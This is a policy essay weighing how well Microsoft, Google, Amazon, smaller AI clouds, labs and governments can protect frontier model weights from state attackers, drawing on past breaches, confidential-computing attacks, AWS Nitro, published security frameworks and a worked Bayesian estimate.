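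Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail requires both physical access and a compromised operating system kernel, although the attack then takes only three minutes. The second requirement is hardly an obstacle for a cloud company that controls the host's kernel and acts against its own customer. A technician secretly working for a foreign intelligence service would need a separate way to compromise the kernel, or a colleague with administrator rights. On confidential bare metal, the tenant controls the kernel, which makes the attack harder for both the company and the technician.

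Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop attacks that require physical access, and neither planned to release fixes for TEE.fail. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to a report about attackers with access to the motherboard. The companies are entitled to set that limit and had published it, but it leaves out protection against rogue data centre employees. They are more likely than almost anyone to get to the motherboard, and they are among the people customers hope confidential computing will stop.

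None of these attacks was demonstrated on Vera Rubin, which uses NVIDIA's own processors instead of Intel's or AMD's. Its GPU memory is built into the same package as the chips, so there is no slot for a cheap interposer. That may make it considerably harder to attack, but it is much newer, so researchers have had far less time to try. Until they have tested it more, an owner with weights on Azure still needs Microsoft to control who opens the servers and to check what they leave inside.

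## Should Microsoft's record raise or lower confidence in hyperscalers?

Microsoft's record should somewhat lower confidence that it can keep model weights from a state, and only slightly lower confidence that Google and Amazon can. An AI developer still has to judge a host partly by its history, because confidential hardware does not yet remove the need to trust whoever runs the data centre. People draw quite different conclusions from Microsoft's history.

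### Three ways to read the record

Critics argue that if a company this rich failed at basic security, nobody should trust it with something harder. The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed a corporate culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management." US senator Ron Wyden (2025) asked the Federal Trade Commission to hold Microsoft responsible for "gross cybersecurity negligence." He compared the company to an arsonist who sells firefighting services to his victims, according to Reuters' *US Senator Wyden pushes FTC to investigate Microsoft for 'gross cybersecurity negligence'* (2025).

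The critics' case is strong because guarding weights is mostly routine work. Someone has to replace keys on time, close old accounts and check every exception, year after year, and a state attacker can wait for a single lapse. Microsoft left a 2016 signing key in use until 2023 and left a test account without multifactor authentication. More advanced controls would need the same upkeep.

But much of Wyden's evidence has little to do with weights. His letter was mainly about ransomware, which he blamed partly on default settings in Windows. Security Boulevard's *Wyden Asks FTC to Investigate Microsoft's 'Gross Cybersecurity Negligence'* adds that he cited the 2025 SharePoint attacks as proof that Microsoft was still falling behind, but those attacks hit software on customers' own servers. The two breaches by state hackers and the later flaws in Entra ID are better evidence for his conclusion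 than most of what he cited.

Microsoft's defenders point out that very few organisations have faced several state attacks and then rebuilt on this scale. In *Microsoft makes 'steady progress' with Secure Future Initiative*, Chambers quotes Charlie Bell, then head of Microsoft's security business, as reporting steady progress "in every area and engineering pillar." Robert Joyce, who sat on the Board that condemned the company, also credited it with significant effort. The attacks showed Microsoft where some of its defences fail, which a host that no state has seriously attacked can only guess.

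Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) put Microsoft's security effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, or about 31,000 person-years. Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted the SL5 standard, describe a top-priority state operation as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. If such an operation lasted three years, it would take 3,000 person-years, about a tenth of Microsoft's effort.

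Comparing total person-years overstates Microsoft's advantage, because Microsoft had to defend everything it runs while the attackers can concentrate on one file. If 1 percent of its effort went into systems near weights, it spent 310 person-years on them, a tenth of the attackers' total. That figure is probably too low, since better sign-in protects weights along with everything else. But person-years measure only effort, and nearly all the evidence of what that effort achieved comes from Microsoft.

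Microsoft's security reforms could also fade. In 2002 Bill Gates told the whole company to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features, but the Board concluded two decades later that Microsoft had drifted away from that priority. The current programme is three years old, and its results so far do not show whether Microsoft will keep it up once the pressure eases.

A more sceptical view is that Microsoft's record hardly matters, because every host would probably fail against a top state attack, and past failures therefore do little to distinguish one host from another. No company yet claims it could stop such an attack. Anthropic conceded in August that no frontier developer had good enough security against the most sophisticated attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand them, and *AI Security Priorities*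 calls defending against them one of the hardest problems in AI security.

That seems right about SL5 but wrong about most state attacks. A host that stops a state's standard operations forces the state to use one of its few top-priority efforts, and some states will decide that a model is not worth it. Russia's foreign intelligence service got into Microsoft by guessing a password, which is evidence of how Microsoft handled ordinary operations in 2023. The record therefore helps in estimating how much effort a theft would take, even if it doesn't show whether the most determined state would succeed.

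### Were the faults Microsoft's own?

Microsoft's security failures are weak evidence about Google and Amazon if they came from Microsoft's own culture and old systems, but they should lower confidence in all three companies if they result from running any large cloud.

Much of what the Board found was particular to Microsoft. Hackers had been attacking identity systems since at least 2009, and every other major cloud provider had changed its designs in response. Amazon gives each customer's users and roles their own keys, which a program uses to derive narrower signing keys. Each signature authorises one specific request, so a thief who intercepts it cannot use it for a different one. Oracle requires a separate pair of keys for each customer. The key stolen from Microsoft worked on both consumer and business accounts.

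Azure's defaults also had a poor reputation among some specialists. In Securosis' *All cloud security failures are IAM failures*, an analyst who had long worried about Microsoft's cloud recalls that Azure at first let customers start a virtual machine that was wide open to the internet, which he says Amazon's and Google's clouds did not allow.

Duo's *CSRB Microsoft Should Refocus on Security After Cloud Intrusion* argues instead that most of the problems behind the breach are neither unique to Microsoft nor simple to fix. The Board's findings partly support this. It listed eight mechanisms that would have helped prevent, limit or detect the attack and noted that each was used by at least one major provider, but it did not say that any provider used all eight. The Board also found gaps in other providers' logs and thought the identity standards used across the industry were too weak for modern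 attackers.

The comparison was also uneven, because the Board studied Microsoft after a breach had exposed the company's mistakes, but learned about Google's, Amazon's and Oracle's designs from meetings with those companies. An equally close look at any of them would probably turn up something embarrassing. Microsoft is also an unusually attractive target for spies because it runs email for so many governments. Storm-0558 wanted American officials' email, which Microsoft hosted.

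The Board wrote that each failing might be understandable by itself, but that together they pointed to Microsoft's culture. Blaming the culture seems fair. Every large cloud provider has old code, acquired companies and pressure to release new products, but Microsoft itself decided to stop replacing keys after an outage, to have no alert for old keys and to leave a false explanation uncorrected for six months. Most of the loss of confidence should be in Microsoft, not in hyperscalers generally.

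### What Google rebuilt after Aurora

Google offers the best precedent for the recovery Microsoft is attempting. In 2009 hackers attacked Google and more than two dozen other companies in a campaign known as Operation Aurora, which industry researchers link to Storm-0558.

Google noticed the intrusion itself, whereas Microsoft learned of Storm-0558's 2023 intrusion from a customer. But Google nearly missed it. Literary Hub's *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google* describes an intern looking at an alarm in December 2009, just after Google had put new tripwires across its network. The alarm might not have existed a few months earlier, and the tripwires were going off so often that Google's engineers spent all their time sorting real attacks from harmless mistakes.

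Google then rebuilt its identity system. Besides recording tokens in a database, it automated key replacement wherever it could and shortened the lifetime of its remaining unrecorded tokens. A stolen key is less useful if it expires before the thief works out how to use it. Google also gave staff hardware security keys and adopted "zero trust," in which being on the company's network doesn't by itself give a person access. According to Dark Reading's *9 Years After*, an intruder who takes over one person's account can then reach only the tools that person is allowed to use. This approach should prevent intrusions like Midnight Blizzard's, which went from a forgotten test account to executives' mailboxes.

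Google's experience supports the optimistic view of Microsoft's reform, because it shows that a company can respond to a state attack by replacing the systems that failed instead of patching them. It also counts against Microsoft, which had the same warning in 2009 and did too little about it. Google has had about 14 more years than Microsoft to finish the work and find its mistakes. It's still hard to say how well the rebuilt systems would hold up against a state that wanted Gemini's weights, because good design is weaker evidence than a successful defence against a known attack.

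### Amazon's locked-out operators

Amazon has tried to prevent its own staff from accessing customer data. Since 2017 it has built its cloud servers on a system called Nitro, and AWS, its cloud division, says that no person or system can log in to these servers or read the memory of customers' workloads. Staff doing maintenance can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which can reach customer data.

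Like confidential computing, this makes repairs harder, an inconvenience Amazon accepted years ago. When AWS cannot diagnose a rare problem on the spot, it has to reproduce it on separate machines with the customer's help.

AWS's claims about Nitro's security have more outside evidence behind them than most cloud security claims. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, reports that AWS hired the British security firm NCC Group to review the design, and that NCC found no gaps that would undermine the company's claims. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, adds that AWS has written the limits on its operators into its service terms. In 2026 AWS also introduced a component that separates customers' virtual machines and comes with 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof, which covers every case within its assumptions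 rather than only the attacks someone thought to test.

Those assumptions leave a thief several options. The servers run only software that AWS has signed, so an attacker would target the people and systems that do the signing. A thief with a model owner's credentials could open whatever the owner can. Physical attacks remain possible in principle, though Nitro includes a security chip intended to resist them. NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design but did not test whether a state could defeat it.

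Nitro also suits rented machines better than services Amazon runs itself, where Amazon's own software has to load the model. AWS built Mantle, the engine that serves models in its Bedrock service, for such cases. AWS says Mantle gives AWS operators no technical means of reaching customers' data. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog says Mantle provides "industry-leading" protection for weights, but she doesn't explain how that protection works or which attackers it should stop.

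Amazon's culture has critics too. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* accused the company of putting speed before security when it launched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The complaint was about the handling of customers' data, not model weights. But the Board made much the same charge of commercial pressure against Microsoft, and Securosis had previously praised Amazon's defaults as better than Microsoft's.

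Amazon appears to be ahead of Microsoft in keeping its own staff away from a tenant's model. Microsoft's nearest equivalent for large models was in preview in November 2026. A single bribed engineer should be able to do less on Amazon's Nitro system than on an ordinary server. There is little public evidence on whether a state could get around it.

### What Google and Amazon promise about weights

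Google's and Amazon's published promises on weights are not much stronger than Microsoft's, despite the better designs.

| Company | What it promises or recommends | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SL2 with additions for models that could cause severe harm through misuse; SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research | Google's own |
| Amazon | A list of controls, with no security level and no mention of states | Amazon's own |
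| Microsoft | Protection against most criminals and insiders for high-risk models; RAND's levels as a benchmark, with no target | Mainly Microsoft's own |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most specific. Its "Security Level 2+" adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, which makes it roughly comparable to what Microsoft promises for high-risk models. Google recommends SL4, the first level aimed at states, only for a model that can, at about the same cost, fully replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities.

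Google also allows itself a lower level if its security matches what other companies apply to similar models, arguing that SL4 helps only if the whole field adopts it. This is partly reasonable, because a state that finds Google too hard to breach will try a weaker rival with an equally good model. But if every company based its security on what the others did, none would have to raise its own first. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside appraisal, welcomes the higher bar for misuse but criticises the reliance on Google's internal judgement.

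Amazon is vaguer about attackers but gives more detail on how it restricts its own staff. People who build and run its data centres cannot log in to the software there, and sensitive operations require two people. This separation would help against a technician working for a foreign intelligence service, who would need an accomplice with access to the software.

All three companies wrote these policies mainly for models they develop themselves. Claude runs on Amazon's and Google's machines as well as on Azure, but none of the policies clearly includes a commitment to Anthropic about it. OpenAI's weights fall outside Microsoft's security tiers because Microsoft holds them without owning them, and the same gap therefore exists at all three hyperscalers, whatever their security records.

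### Would another kind of host do better?

A developer that doesn't trust hyperscalers could rent from a smaller AI cloud such as CoreWeave or Nebius. These firms have the advantage of being young, mostly selling one thing, and having no twenty-year-old email system connected to everything else. A smaller staff also means fewer people for a state to bribe.

On the other hand, a small firm cannot assign tens of thousands of engineers to a security reform, write its own isolation software or learn from years of state attacks. It may rent its buildings and depend on other companies' software for the layers that Amazon designs itself. Some of these firms do take the problem seriously. For example, the security chief of Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, contributed to the SL5 standard. But there is very little public evidence about how such firms would fare against a state, and a lack of known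 breaches at a young company is weak evidence that it is secure.

AI labs could also run their own data centres. This would remove the host's staff as a threat and give one organisation control of everything from the building to the model. A lab could also design the site around protecting weights, which nobody did for Azure. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic has already made some progress in its own systems by limiting outgoing bandwidth and allowing only approved programs to run, although it enforces the bandwidth limit in the network, while RAND's SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware.

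The labs' own security, at roughly SL3, is the weak point. The same essay lists several lapses at the labs. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In March 2026 Anthropic revealed information about Mythos Preview early through a misconfigured publishing system, then accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code. None of these lapses involved weights, and all were smaller than what happened at Microsoft, but they suggest a lab is no more careful than a hyperscaler and has far less practice at running data centres. Moving weights from Azure to a lab's own site would replace the risk of insiders and mistakes at Microsoft with the same kinds of risk at the lab.

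Government facilities have the best tools against spies. Governments can legally investigate applicants in ways companies can't, and they have long experience with isolated networks and shielded rooms. Thiergart and colleagues borrow heavily from rules for rooms that hold classified information, and they require two people with the highest clearance for unescorted entry to the areas where protected models run. They are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5 or whether the government has to take part.

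People with security clearances can still steal secrets. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he took a large number of classified documents from the National Security Agency in 2013. A government host would also gain control over a company's most valuable product, which the company and its foreign customers might reasonably dislike.

The choice depends heavily on what the model is for. An isolated SL5 site suits a model that a lab uses for its own research, but not one that it sells online. Such a site, run by a lab or government, would probably protect an unreleased model better than Azure does. Holding weights at only a few sites would also let outsiders check how a model is used, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). For a model with millions of customers on several continents, the realistic alternatives to Microsoft are Amazon, Google,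 or a lab willing to build something very like a hyperscaler.

### How much should a breach record count?

Some invented numbers show how the evidence combines. Suppose someone starts out 20 percent confident that a host can resist a top state effort, which is odds of 1 to 4. They think a breach record like Microsoft's is five times as likely for a host that cannot resist, so they divide the odds by five to get 1 to 20, or about 5 percent. They then judge that a reform like Microsoft's is twice as likely for a host that can resist, so they double the odds to 2 to 20, or about 9 percent.

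The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | After the breaches | After the reform as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% |
| Starting confidence of 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Starting confidence of 40% | 12% | 21% |
| Breaches only twice as likely for a weak host | 11% | 20% |
| Breaches ten times as likely for a weak host | 2% | 5% |
| Reform equally likely for either host | 5% | 5% |
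| Reform five times as likely for a strong host | 5% | 20% |

Whether confidence rises or falls depends only on which ratio is larger. The ratio is five for the breaches and two for the reform, so confidence falls. If both were two, the reform would cancel the breaches.

The final figure depends most on the starting confidence, because reasonable people differ most about it. Starting confidences of 1 percent and 40 percent give odds that differ by a factor of about 66, while plausible values for the breach ratio might run from two to ten. Two people who agree about Microsoft's history can therefore still disagree about whether to trust it.

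The ratio of five is also less reliable because the public only learns of a breach if the host detects and discloses it. Suppose that 90 percent of weak hosts and 18 percent of strong ones suffer intrusions like Microsoft's, which gives the original ratio of five. If weak hosts detect and disclose 40 percent of these intrusions and strong hosts 90 percent, the public hears of such breaches at 36 percent of weak hosts and 16 percent of strong ones, a ratio of about 2.2. With that ratio, confidence falls to 10 percent after the breaches and recovers to 18 percent after the reform, almost where it began.

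By the same numbers, a clean public record is only about 1.3 times as likely for a strong host as for a weak one, so it would raise confidence that a host is strong from 20 percent to about 25 percent. A smaller cloud with no known breaches therefore deserves a little credit.

It is debatable how much of this discount Microsoft should get. Microsoft detected the Midnight Blizzard attack itself and announced it a week later, as a competent host should. It does not deserve the same credit for Storm-0558. A ratio of three or four seems more reasonable than five or 2.2.

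Treating the reform as a clue also assumes that a host's strength is fixed, but the purpose of a reform is to make a weak host strong. If confidence that the host could resist was 5 percent after the breaches, and the reform had a 10 percent chance of fixing a host that could not, confidence would rise to about 14 percent. That 10 percent may well be too high for a top state effort, because Microsoft has not announced the weight-specific controls that RAND adds at SL3 and SL4.

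For ordinary state operations, the starting confidence should be higher, and the record matters more. Someone who starts at 50 percent and uses the original ratios ends at 29 percent, a drop of 21 points instead of 11.

Microsoft's record is only weak evidence about Google and Amazon. If most of its faults were specific to Microsoft, its record might be only 1.25 times as likely in a world where the other two also have weak security as in one where their security is strong. That would lower a starting confidence of 20 percent in either company's security to about 17 percent.

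### Does AI help the host or the attacker?

All this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the work of finding software flaws. AI now does much of it, much faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that took 30 days to install a patch used to finish well before most attackers were ready. At the new speed, it is exposed for more than 29 of those days.

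A hyperscaler has several advantages over attackers in finding and fixing flaws. It has the source code for its cloud, while an outsider usually has to probe the running service. Midnight Blizzard, however, did get into some of Microsoft's repositories. A hyperscaler can also fix a flaw for every customer with a single repair, and it can afford to scan everything continuously, as Microsoft has begun to do with its AI scanner, MDASH. States stockpile unknown flaws for important operations, and each flaw a host's scanner finds first leaves fewer for them to stockpile.

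Hosts may also get the best tools earlier. AWS had access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of the model. According to Herzog's post, the most important purpose of the model's guardrails is to keep adversaries from using it for deep vulnerability research. The guardrails can do this only if adversaries do not have the weights. The hyperscalers are using these models to protect themselves while storing the weights that would help an attacker most.

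Google concludes from the same development that security above Level 2+ is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but argues that automated defence and adaptation by society could limit the damage from a theft. This might hold in the long run, once defenders everywhere have scanned and repaired their systems. It is less convincing for the first months after a theft, since a state can attack immediately while hospitals and small companies take much longer to install fixes.

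How much a host gains by scanning first also depends on whether its tools find the same flaws as the attacker's. Suppose a service has 100 exploitable flaws and the host finds and repairs 90. An attacker whose tool also finds 90 percent, but independently, would find about nine of the remaining ten. If both sides use similar models, the attacker's tool will tend to miss the same ten. A host therefore benefits from scanning with many different models, as MDASH does, but scanning first protects it less against a state that has developed a tool unlike anything on the market.

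Fixing flaws is now a bigger constraint than finding them. Microsoft was already late in fixing many serious flaws in November 2025, and AI scanners will presumably find more. If AI also writes and tests the fixes, the advantage should shift towards the host. Until then, faster discovery may help attackers more than the host wherever a known flaw is overdue for repair.

Scanning code would also have prevented only part of what went wrong at Microsoft. It might well have caught the missing check that let a consumer key open business mail. It would not have replaced the 2016 key or turned on multifactor authentication for a test account, although AI tools that examine accounts and settings could have flagged both problems. AI also helps attackers search for exposed passwords and keys. On balance, AI probably helps a large, well-run cloud more than its attackers, unless the host is slow to act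 on what its scanners find.
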